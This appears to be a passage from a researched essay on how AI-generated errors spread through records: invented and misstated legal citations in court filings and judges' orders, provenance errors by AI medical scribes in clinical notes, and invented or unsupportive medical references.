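Old entries shouldn't disappear, because the consultant may have to explain to the subcontractor why the booking existed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, mark records as active, in need of verification, useful only as history, or superseded. They build on truth maintenance systems, a technique from the 1970s that records the reasons for each belief and withdraws the belief when those reasons fail. In their test of 300 questions, errors rose from 3 to 11 when corrections no longer spread to dependent records, a difference that could be chance. The researchers also supplied the links between records themselves, which is the hard part in practice.

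The original conversation is worth keeping even after the repair because, as *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) argues, a conclusion can be regenerated from its source but not the other way around. In the same paper, a small model recovered slightly less often when it had both the stale conclusion and the source than when it had only the source (95% compared with 100%). So the superseded date belongs in the history, where the assistant's ordinary searches won't find it.

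Outside the assistant's files, the consultant still has to move or cancel the subcontractor's booking, perhaps for a fee, and tell the client that nobody had agreed to the date in the status report. If the client replies that 14 March suits them better anyway, the booking can stand. The plan should cite that reply and its date, because nobody had approved the change before then.

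## False citations in court records

False citations from AI systems have ended up in judges' orders, even though claims about the law in a court filing should be easier to check than the consultant's delivery date, which one email to the client can settle. Most of these claims cite a published decision, and the opposing lawyer has every reason to look it up. Courts investigate such errors in public, so we know much more about how they spread than we do about errors in private ledgers or project plans.

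A legal citation is a statement of provenance that attributes a rule to a particular decision and shows where to find that decision. For example, "678 F. Supp. 3d 443" refers to page 443 of volume 678 in the third series of the *Federal Supplement*, which publishes decisions of US federal trial courts.

### Invented cases, invented quotations and misstated cases

Suppose a lawyer wants to argue that a supplier may charge for storage when a customer delays a delivery. An AI assistant that drafts the argument can give it a false source in at least three ways:

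- **Invented case:** it cites a decision that no court ever issued.
- **Invented quotation:** it cites a real decision but puts a sentence in quotation marks that isn't in it.
- **Misstated case:** it cites a real decision, perhaps about unpaid rent, that has nothing to do with storage.

An invented case is the easiest error to find. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records. One of them checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million citations and flags those it can't find. An invented quotation takes a little more work, because someone has to open the decision and search for the words. For a misstated case, the only remedy Hicks lists is to read the decision carefully. A lookup might even do some harm here, because a citation that passes looks as though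 somebody has checked it.

Some errors fall between these types. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the research platform Lexis plans to label several kinds, including an invented case name attached to the real address of an unrelated decision. A program that checks only the address will find a decision there and may report no problem.

It's also hard to say what counts as a misstated case. Lawyers routinely argue that an old decision covers a new situation, and their opponents disagree, so a court has to judge when a generous reading becomes a false one. If some other decision does let suppliers charge for storage, the brief states the law correctly but cites the wrong source, like the ledger entry that cites a hotel's invoice for a figure from the booking confirmation. A judge who knows this area well might be the least likely to notice, because the sentence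 sounds right.

### What courts have noticed

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the main count of false citations in court records in a public database he began in April 2025. The database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on material an AI system made up. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. An entry may record a fine, a warning or no penalty.

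Most of the entries involve people who represent themselves. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in October 2026. People representing themselves were involved in 885 (59%) and lawyers in 587 (39%). The lawyers mostly come from small practices. Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases up to October 2025 in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* and found that 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer. But small practices dominate the US legal profession, so this doesn't show that their lawyers are more careless.

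These figures are not error rates, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, and the database covers only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. When Pfefferkorn downloaded the data on 9 October 2025, the database listed no US prosecutors, although a Georgia prosecutor's invented cases had been in a trial court's order for four weeks. The state's supreme court didn't raise them until March 2026.

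The database probably also under-represents misstated cases. Of its 50 newest entries at the end of May 2026, 42 involved something invented, usually a case, and 28 involved a misstated case or rule. Only one involved a misstatement and nothing else. The likeliest reason seems to be that courts seldom read a brief closely unless they find an invented case in it, though it may instead be that AI tools rarely misstate a case without also inventing one.

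The number of cases rose sharply in 2025. By that December the database listed 712 decisions, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The quarterly count may now be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

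Part of this decline may disappear as late entries arrive. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. That is a third more than the 712 in the database at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have added many older decisions afterwards. Better tools would also probably reduce invented cases first, because a tool that can search a legal database can check whether a case exists.

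### Tools that search real decisions

Many products for lawyers search a collection of real decisions and pass the results to a language model before it answers. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025) found error rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, as UNC Law Library reports. Pfefferkorn lists the products as Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it, so their rates include answers that misstated real cases.

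The tests covered versions from 2024 and used GPT-4, now a very old model, for comparison. Today's products may well do much better. The error rates also describe answers to test questions, and a lawyer who checks a tool's answers will file fewer errors than the tool makes.

A newer test suggests the remaining errors are harder to see. The legal AI company Harvey had models write briefs based on real US court records. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions courts had since set aside, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or conceded points their clients didn't need to give up. Hicks doesn't say how often these errors occurred, so the test can't replace the older rates of 17% to 33%.

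Courts have also traced false citations to products that lawyers have good reason to trust. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, and the appeals court warned that even trusted providers' tools carry this risk, according to Vaquill AI. Charlotin also lists *Gharavi v. Google* (January 2026), where a declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that didn't exist. The court found that the error came from relying on Bloomberg Law, a research service, and imposed no sanction because the mistake was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

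### How an invented case got into Westlaw and Lexis

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first high-profile case of this kind, two lawyers filed a brief full of decisions that ChatGPT had made up. On 22 June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. He attached one of the fake decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion as an example. It supposedly came from a federal appeals court, and the attached copy had a watermark reading "DO NOT CITE OR QUOTE AS LEGAL AUTHORITY".

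Westlaw and Lexis, the two major US research platforms, loaded the full text of *Varghese*, a fake decision included as an exhibit in a disciplinary ruling. According to UNC Law Library, they also turned its citations into links, which made it look like ordinary case law. Within a few days, both publishers had replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. Readers could still examine the decision but could no longer follow links from it.

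By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by Lexis's count and 265 times by Westlaw's. Only one court had cited *Varghese*, in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer and described the danger of invented cases.

The quarantine seems to have worked, but this fake decision was easy to contain. It was watermarked, it appeared in a widely read opinion about fake decisions, and a law librarian emailed contacts at the publishers the next morning. An invented case that a judge relies on in an ordinary ruling has none of these protections.

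### From a prosecutor's brief to a judge's order

Hannah Payne received a sentence of life plus 13 years in Georgia for murder and other crimes, and asked the trial court for a new trial. The state supreme court's opinion, which FindLaw publishes as *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, describes how false citations entered the case:

1. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI software to draft briefs opposing a new trial and didn't verify the citations it generated.
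2. Leslie also used the software to draft a proposed order, which is a ruling that one side writes for the judge to sign.
3. On 12 September 2025, the trial court denied Payne's request in an order that Leslie had largely prepared. It cited cases that didn't exist and cases that didn't support the points they were cited for.
4. In December 2025, Leslie filed a brief in the state supreme court that again cited cases for things they didn't say.

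Law & Crime reports that the proposed order was 37 pages and the final one was 33, so the document probably went through at least one edit that left the false citations in place.

The judge's signature turned a prosecutor's argument into a court's ruling, much as the consultant's plan turned the assistant's suggestion into a client's decision. Unlike the client, the judge did approve the order, but later readers would assume that the court had at least looked at the cases cited in it.

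At a hearing in March 2026, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie that the order cited at least five cases that didn't exist. At least five more citations didn't support the points they were cited for, including three invented quotations, according to Court TV's *Court that denied Hannah Payne new trial cited nonexistent cases*. Leslie replied that someone had revised the order after she submitted it. Peterson pointed out that the nonexistent cases were also in her own brief.

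The court then listed nine false citations in the order and demanded an explanation. Leslie admitted that she had used AI without checking its citations, named twelve more cases from her trial court briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her appeal brief.

Even this list had mistakes, although Leslie knew best where the text had come from and was correcting it under a supreme court's scrutiny. One case that she had described as misstated appeared not to exist at all, and the justices found at least one misstated case that she had missed. Both cases were also cited in the trial court's order, so the order contained at least eleven false citations.

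On 5 May 2026, the court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months, required her to complete 12 hours of extra legal training and admonished both her and the district attorney's office. Two justices disagreed with admonishing the office, because the district attorney had apologised and already taken action.

The court also vacated (cancelled) the trial court's order, told the trial court to issue a new one, and barred the lawyers on both sides from preparing it. The justices did not decide whether Payne should get a new trial, and her lawyer complained to Reuters that the state's misconduct was delaying her appeal (Scarcella, 2026).

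A few weeks before the hearing, Peterson had said in a speech that the harm from such filings is "relatively minimal so long as judges read the cases". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor admits using AI in filings flagged by chief justice* (2026) quotes the remark and notes that this apparently hadn't happened in Payne's case. The remark is probably right, but it means that most of the protection depends on one busy judge.

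### Errors from judges' own offices

Judges' staff can also introduce false material into court records. In July 2025, US district judges Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi each withdrew an order after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including invented quotations. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October, the judges said an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both said the orders had gone out before the usual review.

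These orders were fairly quick to fix because the lawyers in each case read them closely and the judges could replace their own orders. In *Payne*, about six months passed between the order and the hearing.

Charlotin also lists *H. C. v. Contreras*, in which a California appeals court reversed a judgment on 28 May 2026. The entry lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI. It gives the tool only as "Implied", so it is weaker evidence of a judge's own use than the two letters are.

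### Corrections that kept the false claim

Some lawyers have corrected filings in ways that made the remaining errors harder to find. In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the new version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

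This edit replaced invented quotations with false paraphrases of the cases. Anyone could have caught the quotations by searching the decisions for them, but a paraphrase has no exact words to search for. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. The plaintiffs still won the fee dispute, so a favourable ruling on the merits is weak evidence that a brief's citations are accurate.

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, the invented cases were removed from the filing, but the statements of law that had relied on them stayed. No citation checker can flag those statements, because they no longer cite anything. The court called the edit a coverup, and the lawyers' side had to pay a little over $110,000, the largest sum in Vaquill AI's count of US lawyer entries.

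Masnick (2026) reports on another correction, from lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, that contained more fake cases.

The explanation for an error can also be false. Brinsa describes an assistant US attorney who filed invented quotations and then told the court that they came from a draft filed by mistake, without disclosing that he had used an AI platform. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. The false account matters for correcting the record as well as for discipline, because a lawyer who filed the wrong draft only needs to file the right one, but if an AI tool supplied the citations, someone has to check all of them.

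### Whether the responses stop false citations from spreading

Fines and suspensions come after a false citation has reached a court, and they vary a lot. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers that Vaquill AI counted, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money above one dollar, with a median of $3,000. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York case in which a lawyer who had filed 23 fake citations argued that 90% of the citations were accurate and still had to pay $5,000. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that an appeals court declined to sanction a creditor's lawyer, with one judge dissenting.

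There is little evidence that these penalties deter people. Canadian courts and tribunals flagged invented cases in 7 decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in the first three and a half months of 2026, according to National Magazine (2026). At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 180. The magazine argues that none of the institutional responses had slowed the rise. The worldwide count has fallen since then, but Charlotin attributes that mainly to better technology.

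Sanctions may do more to encourage honest corrections. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them for six months. It wrote that the penalties might have been lighter if they had disclosed their AI use when they first corrected the filing. Early, complete disclosure helps anyone else who has to find the affected documents. A lawyer who fears a heavy penalty may still prefer to remove the quotation marks and say nothing.

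Publishers' warnings are meant more directly to stop false citations from spreading. Westlaw and Lexis now put a notice above decisions that discuss suspected AI inventions, and they don't link the false citations. Previously, both platforms had sometimes linked an invented case to a real decision with the same citation, which would send a reader to the wrong source. In early June 2026, Lexis had such warnings on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797, while Charlotin's database listed 1,058 US cases, according to UNC Law Library.

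The warnings can be added only after somebody recognises a false citation, so they cover a ruling that discusses invented cases but not one that unknowingly relies on them. Westlaw's standard notice also describes the citations as "not attributable to the Court". That is accurate for *Mata*, where the judge was quoting a lawyer's inventions, but it would be wrong for the first order in *Payne*, where the court had adopted the citations as its own.

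Rules about filings can act earlier. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". "Exist" clearly covers invented cases, but "accurately cited" might mean only that the address and quotations are right, or also that the decision supports the claim. The appeals court in *Farris* more clearly described a duty to verify both "the citations and propositions", as quoted in AEI's *A ceaseless struggle*.

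After *Payne*, judges in a county court near Atlanta began requiring lawyers to disclose when they had used AI in a filing, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026). Disclosure may make a judge read more carefully, but it doesn't show which citations to check. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule and decided against it.

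Another certificate may not help much if the person who signs it doesn't check. Georgia's supreme court already required lawyers to check their filings carefully when Leslie submitted hers. The court's other instructions in *Payne* would do more to interrupt the spread of false citations. The court vacated the order, which removed the derived record, and barred the lawyers from drafting its replacement, so nobody could simply reuse the old text. The justices also urged trial judges to review proposed orders on the assumption that AI may have helped write them.

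Trial courts could do part of that review quickly. A clerk who ran the proposed order in *Payne* through a citation lookup would probably have found the nonexistent cases within minutes. The lookup would not have caught the misstated cases, and to find those, the clerk would have had to read each decision.

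## Errors in clinical notes written by AI scribes

A doctor who reads a colleague's note usually can't look up the conversation behind it. AI scribes now listen to many consultations and draft the notes for the clinician to check and sign. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the health service in England uses 27 different scribes.

A clinical note shows provenance mostly through its layout. In the common SOAP format, "Subjective" contains what the patient reported, "Objective" what the clinician observed or measured, "Assessment" what the clinician makes of it, and "Plan" what should happen next. If a patient describes a flat, red rash over the phone, "flat, red rash" belongs under "Subjective", because putting it under "Objective" would mean that a clinician had looked at the skin. The consultant's plan had the same error,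 since 14 March was a reasonable entry under "Proposals" but a false one under "Decisions".

### From the conversation to the next reader

An AI scribe works from audio, so it misses anything that nobody says aloud. If a patient points to the left knee and says "it hurts here", the recording doesn't show which knee. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, a before-and-after study, the summaries often missed non-verbal cues, and doctors had to review every summary.

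As with meeting notes, software then separates the voices and turns the speech into text. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* distinguishes these two tasks from writing the note. The software can name the wrong speaker or transcribe one drug's name as another's. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* warns that recognition errors may particularly affect notes about people from under-represented groups of speakers.

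Next, a language model selects from the transcript, rewrites the selection in clinical language and puts it under headings. The source of a statement is probably easiest to lose at this step, because people don't say whether they are reporting a symptom, describing a finding or thinking aloud, so the model has to infer it.

The clinician then edits and signs the note. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) studied the edits of 1,295 clinicians and found a median editing time of 93 seconds, according to a summary from the scribe's vendor, Tandem Health. Some scribes write directly into the patient's electronic record. *Beyond human ears* describes others that leave the clinician to transfer the text by hand, which adds a risk of pasting it into the wrong patient's file.

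Once a clinician signs the note, it counts as their own statement. A pharmacist or another doctor who opens it later sees the signature but usually not the recording or transcript, so they can't tell which sentences the clinician dictated and which the model inferred.

### Three scribes and 142 consultations

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count of the errors that current scribes make. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial products, which they call Scribes A, B and C. Of these, 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated US outpatient visits, and 40 were scenarios the researchers wrote. The 565 notes, which include two per consultation from Scribe A, all date from June and August 2026.

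Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each checked the remaining candidate errors against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any they could justify rejecting. GPT-5.4 decided the cases where they disagreed.

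Only 618 candidate findings passed verification. They came from 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The 618 findings include repeats because separate searches could find the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate that they represent about 265 distinct errors. The median note had no findings, and the worst had 18.

The share of notes with a failure was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. This isn't a fair ranking because Scribe A received a finished transcript while the other two worked from audio, so speech recognition could add errors only to their notes. The scenarios the researchers wrote, some with deliberate traps, didn't inflate the overall rate. The consultations with actors had the highest rate, at 43.4%.

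### Examinations and treatments that never happened

Many of the 618 findings are provenance errors. For each kind, the table gives one example, the number of findings, and the number of consultations they came from.

| In the consultation | In the note | Findings | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's name is inaudible | The patient is called "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug | 93 | 34 |
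| The clinician can't examine a rash over the phone | A physical examination section describes the rash | 42 | 10 |
| Someone still has to book an ECG, a heart tracing | The clinic performed the ECG today | 32 | 11 |
| The clinician asks whether an earlier doctor explained the risks of aspirin | The clinician explained them in this consultation | 20 | 8 |
| The patient's maternal grandmother had breast cancer | The patient's mother had it | 18 | 1 |
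| The clinician offers a choice of two antibiotics | The clinician prescribed both | 14 | 4 |
| The patient took their own temperature at home | The temperature is a clinical measurement, and is also wrong (13.7°C) | 13 | 4 |
| The clinician suggests a thumb splint, then takes it back | The splint was applied | 11 | 1 |

Excluding the invented identities, these kinds of error make up 150 findings, about a quarter of the total. In most of the examples, the scribe took something from the conversation and changed who said it, who observed it or whether it happened.

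Scribes B and C both recorded telephone conversations as examinations. In the rash case, the clinician had said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The 42 findings represent about 13 distinct errors. Fox and colleagues don't know how many of the other consultations took place by phone, so they can't give a rate for recording phone calls as examinations.

In the splint case, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, immediately said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica", and chose a wrist brace. Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B also recorded the spica as given. Both treated a withdrawn suggestion as a decision. Anyone who searched the transcript for "thumb spica" would find the phrase and might approve the entry. All 11 findings come from this one exchange, so they show that the error can happen but not how often.

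The invented identities should be discounted most, because none of the products had access to a patient record, which in a real clinic would often supply the patient's name and sex. The same applies in part to the invented dates. When a patient said that a pain "started yesterday", Scribe C wrote that it began on 9 August 2026, the day before the researchers ran that consultation through the software. Excluding the invented identities lowers the share of notes with a failure to 27.3%, and excluding the invented dates as well lowers it to 24.8% (20.8% to 29.0%).

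I would use 24.8% as the starting point for a scribe connected to patient records, but it isn't an estimate for such a product. Using it this way means assuming that the record would prevent every error of these two kinds and cause none of its own. But a connected scribe could copy an old mistake from the record into a new note.

### What happens when the reviewer is less strict

Fox and colleagues then tested how much their method had influenced the count. They had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes again, with the same evidence and settings, and changed only the review instruction and its closing question. The model now had to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable, whereas before it had to reject candidates wherever possible.

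| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding ties | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Lenient toward candidates | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction raised the share of candidates upheld by a factor of 8.5. Adding a second model and a tiebreaker changed that share by only one percentage point. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.5 under the same strict instruction roughly doubled the share of notes with a failure.

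So a figure such as "one note in three" depends on both the scribes and the reviewers. A vendor could truthfully report that 28% or 97% of the same notes contain an error. Similarly, in a study by Vachhani and colleagues (2026), which Fox and colleagues cite, the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reasonable clinical inferences counted as supported. NHS England tells organisations that adopt a scribe to get an error rate from the supplier, but there is no agreed way to calculate one.

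The strict instruction also affected some kinds of error much more than others. In the full set of 5,898 candidates, the reviewers upheld 32.2% of those about a wrong dose or measurement and 24.6% of those about invented content, but only 8.0% of those about history written up as examination and 4.5% of those about plans or possibilities written as done or definite. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but one who wants to reject a complaint about either of the last two kinds of error can usually call the wording a convention or a fair inference.

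Reviewers disagreed most about text under the wrong heading. In the sample of 115 notes, the strict reviewers upheld 4.3% of these candidate errors and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. Some were surely trivial, but headings show where a statement in a clinical note came from, so an audit with a strict standard may report few provenance errors because its reviewers rejected most of them.

### How far to trust the count

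Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which candidates had passed verification. A physician who co-wrote the paper upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. Only 33 of the 618 findings were checked this way, and the confidence intervals for the share upheld extend as low as about 76%.

The researchers had mixed 13 rejected candidates into these samples, all rated important by the reviewing models, and the clinicians considered every one a genuine failure. Together, the two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items. The strict count may miss many real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree when asked to check a flagged error.

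All four authors work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. The company doesn't make a scribe, so it had no product to favour, but it does benefit when buyers worry about how vendors calculate error rates. They released their prompts, the models' verdicts and the transcript evidence for each finding, but withheld the products' names and notes. Other researchers can therefore repeat the method but can't recalculate the figure for a particular scribe.

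The consultations were also tidier than real ones. Because they involved no real patients, nobody can follow up what a wrong entry led to.

### Omissions in earlier audits

Fox et al. summarise earlier audits in which most errors were omissions. Biro et al. (2025) found that omissions made up 54% of one product's errors and 83% of another's. The share was 76.3% across five platforms in Anderson et al. (2025) and 86.3% in Kernberg et al. (2024), who had ChatGPT-4 write the notes. In the census of 565 notes, omissions made up only 23.1% of errors.

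The scribes may have improved, but the method explains much of the gap. The strict reviewers upheld 6.1% of the proposed omissions, a quarter of the rate for invented content. The researchers re-examined 40 rejected omissions and found that the reviewers had rejected a quarter of them because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor who looks only at the medication list would still miss a drug mentioned only under "Plan". Automated judges are also poor at noticing missing facts.

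In an earlier study, Taylor and colleagues (2026) had physicians assess 356 of their own AI-drafted notes, and 18% of the notes had an accidental omission. The census figure is 15.4%. This earlier result is easier to compare with the census than others are, because both figures are percentages of notes.

Error rates per sentence look much lower than rates per note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), which has authors at the scribe vendor Tortus AI, 50 doctors labeled 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found that 1.47% of the note sentences contained invented content and that the notes omitted 3.45% of the transcript sentences. If errors are independent, a 30-sentence note has a 36% chance of containing at least one sentence with invented content (1 − 0.9853³⁰ ≈ 0.36). Real errors cluster, which lowers that chance somewhat, but products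 with reported error rates of "1.47% of sentences" and "one note in three" may be fairly similar in quality.

### Trials in clinics and hospitals

Trials with real patients mostly measure time and workload. Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned physicians to use one of two scribes, DAX or Nabla, or to write notes as usual. The two scribe groups included 48,349 visits. The review *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that DAX raised scores on a well-being questionnaire by 2.83 points and Nabla by 2.69. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, reports that both scribes also continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies.

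The trial identified errors by asking physicians, without comparing notes with recordings. It can therefore confirm that doctors notice serious errors in everyday use, but can't show how many they miss.

*Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters*, a hospital study published in September 2026, followed several professions at more than one site before and after they started using a scribe, and found that the scribe reduced the burden of documentation. The study also assessed note quality, but quality ratings are a weak test of provenance because a clear, complete account of an examination that never took place could score well. The ratings can also be unreliable. In a 2017 study that Fox and colleagues cite, two people rated the same 220 emergency department notes on a widely used scale, and their scores had a correlation of 0.07.

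In the general practice study, doctors' notes recorded more signs, which a clinician observes, and fewer symptoms, which a patient reports, after the doctors started using the scribe. The scribe may have turned symptoms into examination findings, but I think it is at least as likely that doctors described their findings aloud because they knew the scribe was recording. The study's counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

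### Notes that people write

Notes written by people also contain inventions and omissions, and the census didn't include any such notes for comparison. Its 31.3% figure therefore doesn't show that AI scribes have made medical records worse.

Palm and colleagues (2025) compared AI notes with physicians' notes on the same encounters and found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The study came from the scribe's vendor, which had reason to prefer the opposite result, so the finding that more of the AI notes had hallucinations is fairly believable. The exact figures are less believable because they rest on a single yes-or-no rating. The 20% rate for physicians' notes is high enough that reviewers may have counted things the physician knew but nobody said aloud.

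Other comparisons disagree, even about the direction:

- Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave five standard primary care cases to 11 scribes and 18 people. Blinded raters scored the human notes higher on every aspect of quality.
- Across 710 emergency visits, a study cited in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* found that an AI scribe and human scribes wrote notes of similar quality for adults, but the AI's notes for children were worse.
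- In *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe*, a preprint about health care in low- and middle-income countries, handwritten notes had at least five times the rate of moderate or severe hallucinations, distortions and omissions.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the notes that AI scribes were compared with. An AI scribe is more likely to improve on a few handwritten lines from a crowded clinic than on a typed note by someone with time to write it.

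AI scribes may also make different kinds of errors than doctors do. A doctor who has just finished a phone call knows that no examination took place and is unlikely to describe one from scratch. But doctors use templates that fill in a normal examination automatically, so this error predates AI scribes.

### How copying spreads a wrong entry

Electronic records let clinicians copy forward, which means starting today's note from a copy of an earlier one and updating what has changed. This saves time and keeps long-standing problems visible. It also carries old errors into new notes, which have a new date and often a new signature.

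In hospital records, 54% to 78% of the text in successive notes is duplicated, according to a 2010 study by Wrenn and colleagues that Fox and colleagues cite. To estimate roughly how often an error is repeated, suppose that each line has a fixed chance r of being copied into the next note. A wrong line will then appear in r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1 − r) further notes on average, which is about 1.2 notes if r is 0.54 and 3.5 if r is 0.78.

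The calculation assumes that the share of old text in a new note equals the share of an old note's text that is kept, which is true only if notes stay the same length. It also assumes that every line is equally likely to be kept, but a clinician will probably rewrite "slept badly last night" and keep "allergic to aspirin" for years.

In one note from the census, Scribe B recorded a definite aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible. Doctors often give aspirin when they suspect a heart attack. If the next three clinicians copy the allergy forward, a fifth will find four signed notes that agree. All four will be based on a single entry, as were the three files that gave 14 March.

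A scribe that writes each note from that day's conversation gives clinicians less reason to reuse old text, but it may also give later readers more to get through. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, reports that notes grew longer, and *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes increases of 30 to 50 words per entry in some studies. One emergency department study found shorter notes. The duplication figures date from long before AI scribes, and no one seems to have measured how often clinicians copy a scribe's error into later notes.

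### Evidence of harm to patients

There is little evidence that these errors have injured patients. The best-documented real cases come from Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, whose findings Stanciuc reports. One scribe left "null" out of the test result "null demyelination", and the patient was told that they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it.

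A false diagnosis of nerve damage is harmful even if nobody acts on it. The watchdog gathered individual cases, not a sample of notes, so we can't use them to estimate how often errors occur. Patients often caught the errors themselves, which suggests that the collection is missing errors that patients couldn't recognise or never saw.

As of September 2026, there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes (Brady, 2026, *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*). Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer whom Brady interviewed, cautioned, "that doesn't mean there are zero". Malpractice claims can take years, and widespread use of scribes is recent.

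Researchers have barely looked for harm from AI scribes. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* screened 1,450 studies and found six that measured the effects of scribes in real use, with little attention to transcription errors or invented content. Medical Economics (2026) reports that a University of Edinburgh review of how health services introduce scribes found 27 articles, 13 of them empirical.

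The census suggests that harm is possible. Of the 617 findings graded for severity, 476 (77%) were "critical", meaning that they would plausibly change a patient's care or safety. That share doesn't apply to scribe errors in general, because earlier steps had already removed most of the less important candidates.

Even a careful investigator could struggle to connect an injury to an AI scribe. They would have to show that a later clinician relied on the wrong entry, and that the entry came from the software rather than the doctor who signed it. The recording and the scribe's first draft could settle the second point, but if the clinic has deleted both, the signed note doesn't show where the error came from.

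## Medical references that are invented or do not support the claim

Readers can seldom trace a clinical note back to the conversation behind it, but a medical paper lists its sources, and anyone can look them up. A reader has to check both that the cited paper exists and that it supports the sentence that cites it.

Suppose someone writing a health leaflet asks an assistant for evidence that talking therapy works at least as well as antidepressants, and the assistant cites a review of antidepressant trials. The review is real, and its title, journal and link are correct. But its researchers compared the drugs only with each other and with a placebo, so it provides no evidence about therapy. A court filing that misstates a real case has the same fault. The news site NOTUS reported in *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* that the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA)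 report of May 2025 cited a real review in just this way.

### What tests of AI models measure

In 2025, Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, which tests whether the sources that language models cite support their medical statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the results showed that working links didn't guarantee that the sources fully supported an answer, even when a model had searched for material before writing.

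Newer tests mostly check whether the reference itself is right. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a preprint in which Shin and colleagues (2026) had three models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. They found problems with 11.5% of the references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

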